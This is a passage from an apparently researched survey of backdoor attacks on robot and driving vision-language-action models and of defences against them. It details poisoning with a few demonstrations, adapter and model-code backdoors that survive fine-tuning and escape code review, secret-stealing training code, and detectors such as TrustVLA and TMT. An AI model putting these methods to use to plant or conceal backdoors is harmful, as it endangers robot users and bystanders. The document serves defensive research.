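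No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in a 2025 or 2026 driving VLA, fine-tuned the model on clean data and then tested it in closed loop. The evidence on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning in driving models is therefore indirect. It comes from the football test on a VLM that only wrote answers, and from results on robot arms and general VLMs, whose cameras, tasks and training differ from those used in driving.

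Models with frozen backbones would be practical to test first, since only the planner needs training. As suggested earlier for robots, researchers could compare clean and backdoored backbones, here on Bench2Drive routes with the trigger object beside the road, and count collisions and sudden stops separately. Repeating the test with the backbone unfrozen would show whether training on ordinary driving data removes the backdoor as thoroughly as training on 3,000 clean images did in LLaVA.

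## Poisoned demonstrations, adapters and model code shared with checkpoints

An attacker who can't tamper with the base model can still plant a backdoor through demonstrations, adapters or model code. Fine-tuning on clean data may overwrite what a model learned from poisoned demonstrations. Its effect on an adapter depends on how the user loads the adapter, and it never changes the model code.

### How few poisoned demonstrations are enough

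An attacker poisons demonstrations by adding a trigger to some of the recordings in a dataset and changing the recorded actions, so that the user's training teaches the model to associate the trigger with the changed actions.

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to make a robot arm let go of what it was holding. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the 432 demonstrations of LIBERO's Spatial suite, following the OpenVLA-OFT recipe with LoRA. To poison a demonstration, they added a red dot to the camera image while the gripper was holding an object and changed the recorded action from keeping the gripper closed to opening it.

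In the tests, the simulator showed the dot once the arm had lifted the object above a set height. The attack counted as a success only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. This attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures control over the robot, unlike the ASRs for BadVLA and INFUSE. The team also tested a word in the instruction as the trigger.

| Share of demonstrations poisoned | ASR with the red dot | ASR with a trigger word |
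|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.67% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.83% | 66.67% |
| 0.31% | 98.67% | 31.17% |

The lowest share, 0.31%, is one or two of the 432 demonstrations. The models with the red-dot backdoor kept at least 98.5% of the clean model's success rate on ordinary tasks.

The trigger word's effect varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. Xu, Li and colleagues trained three models for each setting. At 1.25%, the scores vary so much that the word must have worked almost every time in two models and almost never in the third. At 0.31%, it worked in only one of the three. Two teams that trained on the same poisoned data could therefore get one dangerous model and one in which the trigger does almost nothing.

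The red dot was reliable only near where the model had seen it during training. Moving it from the top-left corner to the centre of the image cut the ASR from 99.5% to 0.5%, although changing its shape, size or opacity made no difference. This sensitivity to position probably explains why the attack was much weaker on a real Franka arm running π0-fast, with a blue cube as the trigger. The cube's position in the image shifted as the arm and camera moved, and the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials, even with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned.

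*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) reports a stronger effect on a real robot, using an invented word as the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned SmolVLA to pick up a Lego brick with a low-cost SO-101 arm and place it on a black square. They first trained it on 320 clean demonstrations, then continued training with zero, one or three poisoned demonstrations added. Each poisoned demonstration pairs an instruction containing the trigger word with recorded actions that send the arm to a fixed position.

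| Poisoned demonstrations added | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

In the first row, the strange word disrupted even the unpoisoned model, so the effect of one poisoned demonstration is the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, not from 50%. Each figure measured with the word present covers 90 attempts, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

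The way the robot failed also changed with the number of poisoned demonstrations. After one, the model's predicted movements stayed close to normal but were too imprecise to finish the task. After three, the arm went to the attacker's fixed position. The trigger word worked anywhere in the instruction, although it was always at the start in the poisoned demonstrations.

However, the researchers trained only one model for each row. Since the word triggers in *DropVLA* varied so much between runs, another SmolVLA run might have needed more or fewer poisoned demonstrations.

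SmolVLA's base model also learned from community demonstrations, and *!Imperio, smolVLA* estimates that poisoning 1% of them would take about 230 poisoned demonstrations. The community datasets average about 48 demonstrations each, so an attacker would have to contribute about five datasets of average size. The number needed may not grow with the dataset, however. The study cites work by Souly and colleagues on language models, in which a nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough across models of very different sizes.

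### What a poisoned model can make a robot do

An operator would probably notice an arm that drops things or freezes, but other attacks produce behaviour that looks more like ordinary work. GoBA, from 2025, uses a physical object as its trigger and sends the robot to the wrong object or destination. The arm might still move smoothly and competently, in which case a check for collisions or sudden movements would not stop it.

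Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, aim for a failure that looks like a near miss. Their attack takes advantage of action chunking, in which a model predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before the model looks at a new image. In the models they attacked, each action is a small change in position, so errors within a chunk add up:

E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ₍K₋₁₎

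Here K is the number of actions in the chunk, δ is the deviation that the backdoor adds to each action, and E is the total final error. A deviation of 1 mm per action adds up to 5 cm after 50 actions. A model that received a new image after every action could correct the error along the way. In the team's tests, the attack became much more effective when they lengthened the chunk from one action to four.

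In the poisoned demonstrations, the arm gradually curves away from its normal path as it approaches an object. The deviation starts and ends smoothly, so a filter for jerky movement should not detect it. Xu, Shang and colleagues show camera frames and a plot of the arm's path from one task, in which the arm follows its normal route and then drifts slightly to one side.

They poisoned one demonstration per task, or about 2% of the data, and tested two models on LIBERO. Without the trigger, VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with 0.5 billion weights, succeeded 95.3% of the time, and π0 92.4%. Their ASR is the share of this ordinary success that disappears when the trigger is present. The ASRs were 93.2% for VLA-Adapter and 92.7% for π0, so both models still succeeded about 6% or 7% of the time with the trigger. Like BadVLA's, this score doesn't show whether the arm drifted in the direction the attacker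 chose.

A real attacker would find it difficult to time the trigger. In both *DropVLA* and *SILENT DRIFT*, the simulator adds the trigger to the image just when the arm has lifted an object or is about to reach one. A sticker on a workbench would be in view much earlier, so the attacker would have less control over when the robot failed.

### Whether these backdoors would survive clean fine-tuning

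The scores for the red dot, the invented word and the gradual drift all come from models tested straight after the poisoned training. They don't show what would happen if someone published one of these models and a customer fine-tuned it on clean data.

*DropVLA* poisoned a model on the Spatial suite and tested it on the Goal suite without training it there. The red dot still worked 96.27% of the time, which shows that the trigger works during unfamiliar tasks. The result isn't evidence that the backdoor survives further training, because the model's weights had not changed since the poisoning.

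The closest evidence on persistence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared INFUSE with a simple image-patch attack. The patch attack had little effect left after clean fine-tuning, which suggests that a backdoor learned from poisoned examples and not designed to last may fade considerably when a customer trains the model further.

A backdoor that opens the gripper might be an exception, because a robot has to open its gripper in almost every task. Clean fine-tuning will preserve that ability and can weaken only its connection to the trigger. SmolVLA's fixed arm position has no use in ordinary work, so further training might disrupt it sooner. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning models with each backdoor on the same amount of clean data.

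Persistence matters less if the poisoned recordings are in the customer's own training set. If a team became suspicious of its model and started over from a clean base model, training on the same dataset would reintroduce the backdoor.

### How a backdoor travels with an adapter

A user can keep a LoRA adapter as a separate file, which leaves the base weights W unchanged, or merge it by adding the product of its two matrices, BA, to W and saving the sum as an ordinary checkpoint. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so any backdoor in B and A works in both.

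A user can completely remove a backdoor in a separate adapter by deleting the adapter, because the base weights never changed. If the adapter has been merged into the base model, the user needs a copy of the original base model to undo the merge. Someone who downloads a merged checkpoint from a third party may not know that an adapter was merged into it.

Further training on clean data can then take several forms:

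- **Training the same adapter further** can change B and A, and may weaken the backdoor.
- **Adding a second adapter** gives W + BA + B₂A₂. If the user keeps the first adapter fixed, its backdoor stays in place, and the second can only counteract it.
- **Merging and then training all the weights** turns the backdoor into part of an ordinary checkpoint, which the training can change.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested how easily an attacker can put a backdoor in an adapter. The adapter turned a small Qwen language model into a filter that recognises prompts containing hidden malicious instructions. A short trigger phrase made the filter label such prompts as harmless.

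Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the attack succeed 100% of the time, while the filter was still correct on about 95% of ordinary prompts. With ten poisoned examples, the attack almost never worked. A larger model, with seven billion weights, learned the backdoor from fewer examples, and the attack succeeded 58% of the time with five.

The adapter's size also affected the attack's success. LoRA's rank is the width of the two thin matrices, which limits how much the adapter can change the model. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and reached 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was almost the same at every rank, so a user could not have told the adapters apart by testing them on such prompts. Xu, Li and colleagues used rank 32 for their OpenVLA attack.

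The attacker didn't fully control what the adapter reacted to. Lelle trained it with a citation of one internet standard, and it then reacted to other citations from the same series 96% of the time, but to similar citations from other organisations only 17% of the time. On a Llama model, the same training made the adapter react to a common word in the phrase instead. If robot adapters behave like this, a backdoor meant for one object might also respond to related objects, and could be triggered by accident.

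Checking the base model doesn't protect the user from any of this. The hash of the downloaded base, a short fingerprint of the file, will match the one its developer published even if the adapter contains a backdoor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list adapters as a separate route for attackers because the attacker needs no role in the user's training. They also found that how well attacks work depends heavily on the model, so Lelle's figures may not carry over to a VLA.

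*DropVLA* is the closest evidence that an adapter alone can carry a backdoor for a robot model, because Xu, Li and colleagues used LoRA to train the backdoor into OpenVLA. But the OpenVLA-OFT recipe also trains a new action head and a robot-state projector, which may hold some of the backdoor. Anyone who shared the result would have to publish these networks with the adapter. The graffiti attack on driving models put its backdoor in the adapter alone, but those models only answered questions.

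Researchers could test a robot adapter directly by planting a backdoor while training only B and A, then loading the adapter file onto a clean copy of the base model and measuring how often the trigger works. Repeating the measurement after each kind of further training would show which kinds remove the backdoor.

### Backdoors in the model's code

Weights are useless without a program that specifies how to combine them. Popular software libraries include this program for many models. If a model has a new design, its publisher often supplies the program alongside the weights, and the user has to allow it to run.

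Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, required users to run code supplied with the model. They attribute this trend to custom designs such as Qwen3-VL, the backbone of AutoMoT and LabVLA. They also cite Siddiq and colleagues, who counted more than 45,000 repositories with model code that runs automatically across five platforms. None of these platforms isolates the code from the rest of the user's computer.

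#### A backdoor that training cannot reach

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, put a backdoor in the program and left the model's learned weights alone. Their change adds one step after a chosen layer i:

φ̃ᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) + s · T(x)

Here φᵢ(x) is the model's internal representation of the input x after that layer, T(x) is a detector that outputs 1 if the trigger is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and s is a fixed vector. If the trigger is present, the program adds s, which pushes the representation towards the behaviour the attacker wants. Otherwise, the extra term is zero and the model works exactly as before.

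The attacker calculates the vector s before publishing the model. They average the model's representations of prompts that show the target behaviour, subtract the average for ordinary prompts, and multiply the difference by a chosen strength.

Clean fine-tuning has no way to remove this step. The detector contains no trainable weights, and the program stores s as a fixed value that the optimiser ignores. Even if the user made s trainable, its gradient would be:

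∂L/∂s = T(x) · ∂L/∂φ̃ᵢ(x)

In clean data T(x) is always 0, so the gradient for s is 0 and s stays the same. Fine-tuning can affect this backdoor only by changing the layers around the added step. The same vector might then push the model towards something other than the attacker's goal.

Briglia and colleagues base their argument for persistence on this design, and their main results come from models that had no further training. The mechanism will certainly remain if the user keeps the program, but its effect after fine-tuning is less certain, especially when a developer turns a VLM into a robot model. A vector that makes a VLM refuse to answer has no obvious meaning for a robot arm, so an attacker would do better to calculate s from a finished robot model.

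A developer can remove this backdoor by loading the downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the original code, which doesn't contain the detector. The vector s may still be in the weight file, but the trusted code doesn't use it. Replacing the code would not remove a backdoor from poisoned weights.

#### How well it worked and whether people noticed it

In one test, the trigger made two VLMs refuse harmless requests. On two sets of questions about images, Qwen3-VL refused 100% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7% of the time on one set and 99.8% on the other. In another test, the trigger made both models describe every harmful image as harmless. Their accuracy without the trigger didn't change.

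The method was less precise in an image-search system, where the goal was to return more pictures of women. With the trigger, the share of top results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of searches that put the correct image first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%. With a similar loss of precision in a robot, an attacker would find it easier to stop the robot than to steer it. All the triggers were in the text, and code to detect an object in a camera image would probably be longer, which might make it easier to notice.

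Briglia and colleagues then asked 14 machine-learning practitioners, mostly doctoral students, to review the code. Each received a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP, and had 15 minutes to choose the one they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored file for Qwen3-VL and ten chose it for BLIP, and none of the 14 raised a security concern.

The researchers then told the reviewers that there might be a backdoor, described roughly how it would work and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several people pointed to harmless code instead.

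The group was small and the second review was short, so a careful audit might do better. But the reviewers received only the relevant files, while most users would have to search a whole repository. A program that compares files line by line would have immediately shown the changes to a user who had a trusted original and thought to compare them.

The team also built a detector that tracks changes in the model's internal representations from layer to layer. It caught all 500 triggered prompts in Qwen3-VL, with false alarms on 2.6% of ordinary ones. At that rate, a robot that ran its model once a second would raise a false alarm about every 40 seconds. The detector can identify a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't establish that a model is safe before deployment.

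#### Code that steals training data

The attack by Li, Zhou and colleagues hides malicious code in the model that runs while the user fine-tunes it. The code looks for text such as passwords and access keys and makes the model memorise them. Once the user puts the model online, the attacker retrieves the secrets by sending it special queries. The attack works even if the training computer has no internet connection.

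The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets and fine-tuned a Llama language model with LoRA. The attacker recovered at least 98% of the secrets exactly, and performance on the intended tasks fell by no more than 3%. The attacker also recovered every secret when the researchers trained all the weights on one of the datasets, so avoiding adapters would not have prevented the attack.

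The user would have little warning. The code hides its extra training from the reported loss and slows the run by 13.8%. Four code-scanning tools raised no alerts, and two AI models used as auditors failed to identify the attack in 30 attempts. Differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can learn from any one example, stopped the theft but removed more than half the benefit of fine-tuning. Malicious code could also switch that protection off.

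Li, Zhou and colleagues tested only language models. A robot that outputs only motor commands would be a poor means of extracting stolen text, though a VLA that can still answer questions might not be. The broader risk for robots is that code that can make a model learn extra material during the user's fine-tuning could also teach it a triggered movement, even if the user hoped that fine-tuning would clean the model.

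### What a safe file format prevents

Python programs have long saved model weights with pickle, a format that can contain instructions as well as data. Opening a malicious pickle file can run the attacker's code before the model has processed anything. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them, so opening the file doesn't run code from it.

The safetensors format protects the user's computer but doesn't ensure that the model will behave as expected. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, which safetensors stores like any others. The format also has no effect on a separate program that the publisher supplies with the weights.

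| Where the attack is | Does safetensors prevent it? | Can clean fine-tuning remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickle file | Yes | No, they run when the file opens |
| Model code supplied with the weights | No | No, but replacing the code can |
| A separate adapter | No | Only if training changes or counteracts it; deleting the file works |
| Base or merged weights | No | Sometimes, depending on the backdoor and the training |

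Attackers have already used the software around AI models. Briglia and colleagues cite a March 2026 supply-chain incident involving LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models. The incident involved ordinary software, not a model's weights or design.

In all of these studies, researchers made the backdoored robot and driving models themselves, so the results can't show how often attackers do the same. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a dropped object or missed grasp caused by a backdoor looks much like any other failure.

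## Detecting and removing a backdoor without a clean copy of the model

A team that suspects a downloaded model usually has no clean version to compare it with, so its options depend on what else it has. It always has the camera images. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also change the weights and record the model's internal features. It can collect clean rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task with no trigger in view. It rarely has examples of the trigger, because it doesn't know what the trigger is.

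Defences that need only the images or the weights are the easiest to try, but they have mostly failed on robot models. Methods that compare the model's internal features with those from clean rollouts have done much better.

### Changing every camera image

The simplest defence alters each image before the model receives it, to try to destroy the trigger. Zhou and colleagues tried this on OpenVLA models that still had the INFUSE backdoor after clean fine-tuning. They tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and added random noise, which obscures it. They also tried resetting some of the model's modules. The table shows each defence at its strongest setting.

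| Defence | Success without trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| JPEG compression | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Random noise | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Resetting 20% of modules | 93.2% | 90.4% |

Even these small drops in ASR overstate the benefit. If Zhou and colleagues kept the same clean model as their baseline, ASR falls under noise almost entirely because the robot does worse on ordinary tasks, which also lowers this measure. The robot would still have succeeded in only about 3% of triggered attempts, the same as with no defence.

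Fu and colleagues repeated the JPEG and noise tests on both BadVLA and INFUSE, with 500 triggered attempts in each LIBERO suite. The robot never completed its task, so the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. They define ASR as the share of a model's ordinary success that disappears when the trigger is present. Even without the trigger, noise reduced the BadVLA model's success rate on LIBERO-10 from 94.0% to 85.0%.

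Zhou and colleagues suggest that object triggers survive because the model recognises the object rather than relying on fine detail in the pixels. A blue mug, for example, is still recognisable after compression. The robot also has to find the bowls and bottles it works with in the same image, so a distortion strong enough to hide the mug would probably stop the robot from doing its job. A plain block of pixels also survives because it has little fine detail to lose. Compression might still destroy a faint pattern like BadVision's.

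### Resetting or pruning the weights

Resetting assumes that the backdoor is in the parts of the model that have changed most. The defender ranks the modules by how much their weights differ from a reference checkpoint, then restores the ones that differ most.

A team without a clean copy will struggle to find a suitable reference model. If the team compares its fine-tuned model with the checkpoint it downloaded, the largest changes will probably be in the action head, where INFUSE does not plant its backdoor. Restoring poisoned modules from that checkpoint would only bring back the attacker's weights.

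Fu and colleagues gave the defender a clean base model as the reference and reset 20% of the modules. INFUSE's average ASR fell to 60.1%, a much larger drop than Zhou and colleagues found. Results varied widely by suite, with the robot succeeding in 77.2% of triggered attempts in Spatial but only 1.0% in Goal. The two ASR formulas differ, but not enough to explain the gap between the papers. Zhou and colleagues describe their version of the defense only briefly, so they may have used a different reference.

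The same reset had almost no effect on BadVLA, whose average attack success rate stayed at 99.9%. BadVLA makes only small changes to the projector, so the projector may not have ranked among the most changed modules. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to where a backdoor is.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that hardly respond to clean data, then trains the model further to repair the damage. When Fu and colleagues tried it on INFUSE, the robot lost most of its ordinary abilities. In the Spatial suite, it failed all 500 ordinary attempts. In the Object suite, where pruning did the least harm, it succeeded in 43.0% of ordinary attempts and still failed all 149 triggered attempts. Most of these runs were incomplete, and more careful pruning might do less damage. Pruning seems better suited to ATAAT, which puts its backdoor in dormant neurons.

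### Finding and replacing the suspicious part of an image

A defence that locates the trigger in an image can avoid damaging the rest of it. Two methods locate the trigger by using clean rollouts to learn what the model's features normally look like. Neither requires the defender to know the trigger or retrain the robot model.

The rollouts have to be free of the trigger, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows what the trigger is. If it is a common object, it might be on the table during some of the recordings, and the detector would then learn to treat the triggered features as normal. Using only successful attempts reduces this risk for backdoors that make the robot fail.

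#### Reconstructing visual tokens

The earlier method, Bera (Li, Fu and colleagues, *When Attention Betrays*, February 2026), is based on how a trigger changes attention, the set of weights that determines how much each token influences the others. In a backdoored model's vision encoder, the trigger barely changed attention in the early layers, but in the later layers it shifted attention from the task objects to itself.

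Bera uses this in three steps:

1. It compares each image token with tokens from clean, successful attempts. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ), where b is the token's features, μ is the clean average and Σ describes how the clean features vary together. A token with a large s is unusual.
2. It looks for tokens that receive unusually high attention in the middle and later layers, and keeps only those that are also unusual by the first measure.
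3. It masks the matching parts of the image, and a separate network fills them in from the surroundings. The robot model then receives the repaired image.

For the attention step, Li and colleagues sort the tokens into six groups and keep the group with the highest attention. They chose six to match the number of joints in the robot arm, but the number of joints has no obvious connection to how attention is spread over an image.

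Bera was tested on real robots with backdoors planted through poisoned demonstrations. The trigger in the main tests was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view, and it made the robot perform a dangerous action such as hitting a teddy bear. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only trials in which the robot performed the attacker's chosen action. Across four tasks with 30 trials each, Bera reduced ASR from 90–97% to 3–7% on OpenVLA. On another model, DexGraspVLA, ASR fell from a similar level to 3–13%. Ordinary task success fell by no more than one trial in 30.

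Even when the robot avoided the dangerous action, it didn't always complete its task. With Bera running, DexGraspVLA succeeded in 74.2% of triggered trials on average, compared with about 86% of ordinary ones. The best of the other defences, which masks parts of the image at random, reached 34.2%.

Bera worked less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene, and a real attacker would have good reason to choose such an object. The demonstrations also pair one image taken before the robot moves with the whole movement that follows, so the results provide little evidence about a trigger that comes into view halfway through a task.

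#### TrustVLA

Fu and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on Bera, published TrustVLA in July 2026. TrustVLA checks that it has found the right part of the image before replacing it.

TrustVLA first passes the features of every token, at every layer, through the language model's output layer. This gives a score for each of the V words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. The method turns these scores into a total amount of evidence, S, and calculates the uncertainty:

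EU = V / (S + V)

In an ordinary scene, EU varies across the image. In the BadVLA and INFUSE models, the trigger made it nearly uniform in the later layers and unusually varied in the first. TrustVLA combines several such measurements into one score and raises an alarm if the score is well above its usual range in clean rollouts.

After an alarm, TrustVLA uses attention to suggest small regions that might contain the trigger, each covering at most about 6% of the image. It hides each region in turn and recalculates the score. If hiding a region brings the score back to normal, that region probably caused the alarm, so TrustVLA fills it in from the surrounding image and lets the robot continue. If no small region restores the score, the system reports a problem and should stop the robot.

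On OpenVLA, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered attempts with the BadVLA backdoor and all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 4,000 attempts without the trigger. Without the defence, the robot never completed its task when the trigger was present. The next table shows how often it did with TrustVLA.

| LIBERO suite | BadVLA, with TrustVLA | INFUSE, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|
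| Spatial | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Object | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Goal | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 84.0% | 86.6% |

Fu and colleagues tested the INFUSE models after clean fine-tuning. The results show that a detector can still recognise a backdoor that a customer's own training has failed to remove.

Most of the remaining failures with BadVLA seem to come from choosing the wrong region. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the trigger's exact location, average success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%. With TrustVLA, the backdoored π0.5 on a real arm completed 24 of 30 triggered attempts at stacking blocks and 15 of 30 at collecting toy strawberries, close to the 28 and 17 it completed without the trigger.

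TrustVLA also needs enough clean data to set its threshold. In a separate test on recorded features, it gave false alarms on 17.2% of clean samples when the defender set the threshold with five samples, and on 2.5% with 40.

TrustVLA's search for the region causes a delay that could matter on a real robot but isn't apparent from the average running time. OpenVLA took about 107 milliseconds to answer each request for new actions, and TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds when there was no trigger. With a trigger, the average extra time was at most 50 milliseconds, but the search ran in only 3% to 8% of requests. These figures imply that one search takes roughly 0.4 seconds, during which the robot must wait or carry on with its earlier actions.

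Fu and colleagues also tested their detector, TrustVLA, against a simple backdoor trained to avoid it, and TrustVLA still caught all 50 triggered attempts in each of two settings. The test was small, and a study dated November 2026 reports backdoors built to avoid such detectors.

### Detecting backdoors on unfamiliar tasks

A robot in use will encounter tasks that were not in its clean rollouts. Like an attack, a new task changes the images and the model's features, so a detector can easily flag it as an attack. *TMT* (October 2026) describes a detector designed for this problem.

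TMT has two branches, either of which can raise an alarm. The token branch learns what normal tokens look like as they enter the backbone, and the transition branch learns how they normally change from one layer to the next.

To train the token branch, the defender takes the tokens X from a clean rollout and mixes them with random noise ε:

Z = (1 − t)X + tε

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. A small network f learns to predict ε − X from the mixture, with the average of the model's previous tokens as context. When t is 0 there is no noise in the mixture, and because the noise averages to zero, the best prediction is −X. The score for new tokens is therefore:

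s = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (number of values in X)

For familiar tokens, f(X) is close to −X and the score is close to zero. Unfamiliar tokens usually give a higher score.

The transition branch uses a second network to predict how each layer will change the tokens. If H is the set of tokens at layer ℓ, the network learns to predict:

Δ = (H at layer ℓ + 1 − H at layer ℓ) / (the usual size of the change at that layer)

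A large prediction error suggests that the model is processing the input unusually. TMT monitors this error at one chosen layer and averages it over the tokens where it is largest.

#### How TMT chooses its layer

TMT chooses the layer only after what its developers call a confirmed backdoor incident. The robot first has to run tasks that were in the clean rollouts. When the token branch flags one of these runs, the system checks whether the changes between layers were also unusual. If they were, it counts the run as an incident and selects the layer with the largest deviation. The confirmation comes entirely from the detector's own scores, and nobody checks whether there was a trigger.

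TMT therefore needs no labelled examples of the trigger, but it must catch the backdoor once before the transition branch is ready. This matters because on unfamiliar tasks the token branch, on its own, detected only 0.57% of triggered runs with GoBA, the backdoor that sends the robot to the wrong object, and 15.2% with DropVLA, which opens the gripper. If the trigger first appeared during an unfamiliar task, TMT would probably miss either attack. On familiar tasks, the token branch detected 95.4% of GoBA runs and all DropVLA runs, so it would have a good chance of catching a first incident. A false alarm that passed both checks could make TMT select the wrong layer.

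#### Results on unseen tasks

TMT trains its detector on clean rollouts from three LIBERO-10 tasks and tests it on the others, using OpenVLA-OFT. It measures the delay by the number of requests to the model, each of which returns a short sequence of actions.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | Ordinary runs with a false alarm | Average delay, in requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
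| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |

The delay was measured only on runs in which TMT raised an alarm after the trigger appeared. For GoBA, the alarm usually came straight away, so there would often be time to stop the arm before it reached the wrong object. But at that false alarm rate, a robot that did 100 ordinary tasks a day would stop unnecessarily about nine times a day.

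The DropVLA result is less useful than its detection rate suggests. A successful DropVLA attack opens the gripper almost at once, but TMT's alarm came more than five requests after the trigger on average. By then the robot would usually have dropped whatever it was holding, though the alarm could still prevent a second accident.

BadVLA is fairly easy to detect because it makes the robot's behaviour break down. ReDiffuser, a more general anomaly detector, also caught every BadVLA run, with false alarms in 4% of ordinary runs, but it caught only 15.14% of GoBA runs. TrustVLA did as well as TMT on BadVLA, but on GoBA it detected only 18% of triggered runs and gave false alarms in 50.86% of ordinary ones. It caught almost no DropVLA runs.

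TMT's developers adapted these competing methods themselves and may not have found the best settings. But their BadVLA result for TrustVLA agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding, so poor adaptation probably doesn't fully explain the results. TrustVLA looks for signs that the trigger has disrupted the model's internal processing, and a backdoor that makes the robot perform a different task smoothly may leave fewer such signs. The developers also describe their comparison as post hoc, so a new test with every setting fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

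They then tested GoBA on a real arm running π0.5. In one example, an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife when it was told to put a carrot in a pot. After training on two tasks, TMT detected every triggered run on two others and gave no false alarms. But a simple detector that used only the robot's state, such as its joint positions, got the same score, so this test was probably too easy to show how much TMT's more complicated method adds.

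### What the robot does after an alarm

A detector prevents harm only if it raises the alarm early enough and the robot then responds safely. Much of this remains unresolved in the robot studies.

| Method | Tested after clean fine-tuning | Delay before the alarm | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bera | No test reported | Not reported | Continues with a repaired image |
| TrustVLA | Yes for INFUSE, no for BadVLA | Not reported by its developers; none for BadVLA in *TMT* | Continues with a repaired image, or stops if no repair works |
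| TMT | No test reported | 0 to 5.68 requests on OpenVLA-OFT | Not specified |

The delay can also depend on the robot model. For GoBA on VLA-Adapter, TMT detected 83.33% of triggered runs but took 9.92 requests on average, compared with 0.28 on OpenVLA-OFT. A detector may therefore be slower on a team's own model than it was in the published tests.

Repairing the image lets the robot keep working, but the repair can remove something the robot needs to see. In a small LIBERO-10 test of TrustVLA, failures were concentrated in two tasks that involved placing objects in cluttered scenes. If the trigger is next to a mug that the robot has to pick up, replacing that part of the image could also hide the mug.

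Stopping after an alarm is often safer, but it partly helps an attacker who only wants to disrupt the robot, because they could stop it whenever they liked by leaving the trigger object in view. A sudden stop can also be dangerous if the arm is holding something heavy or the model is driving a car. The response to an alarm therefore has to suit the machine and what it is doing.

### Removing the backdoor when the trigger is known

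Run-time detectors leave the backdoor in the weights. *TMT* also describes a way to remove it through training, called self-distillation. This method uses two copies of the backdoored model, a fixed teacher and a student that learns from the teacher.

The defender sets up two matching simulated scenes, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher receives only images from the clean scene, where it behaves normally, and its actions control the robot in both scenes. The student then learns to produce those actions from either set of images:

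L = average of ‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(o′) − teacher(o)‖²

Here o is an image without the trigger and o′ is the matching image with the trigger. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour. The second penalises the backdoor directly, which clean fine-tuning does not do.

The method worked well on LIBERO-10. Each cell shows success without the trigger, followed by success with it.

| Backdoor | Before | After |
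|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% / 0% | 91.8% / 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% / 0.4% | 94.6% / 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% / 0% | 94.4% / 95.5% |

Self-distillation doesn't require a clean model, but the defender must already know the trigger or have recovered it, because half of the training images contain it. The method is therefore suited to repairing a model after an investigation, not to use as a precaution on every downloaded model. It might not remove a second backdoor with a different trigger.

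TrustVLA could perhaps supply the missing information, since it finds the part of the image that caused an alarm. An engineer could identify the object there and place it in new training scenes. Neither paper tests this combination. It would also take more work outside a simulator, because the team would have to repeat the same movements with and without the object or edit the object into recorded images.

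The developers call these results preliminary and don't report fine-tuning the repaired models again. A customer would want to know whether the trigger still has no effect after the model learns a new task.

### Purification methods for general VLMs

Two recent methods for general VLMs don't require the defender to know the trigger. One acts while the model runs, and the other changes the weights once.

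CleanSight, from March 2026, looks for an unusual balance of attention between the image and the text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that the trigger drew attention away from the user's question. CleanSight therefore calculates this ratio in the middle layers:

S = attention to image tokens / attention to tokens in the question

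CleanSight uses a small set of clean examples to determine which values are normal. If an input falls too far outside that range, CleanSight stops image tokens that receive unusually high attention from influencing later layers. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues spread attention evenly over the image, and the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still there. Changing the pixels did little to stop the backdoor in the same kind of model, which is consistent with the poor results of JPEG compression and noise as defenses for robots.

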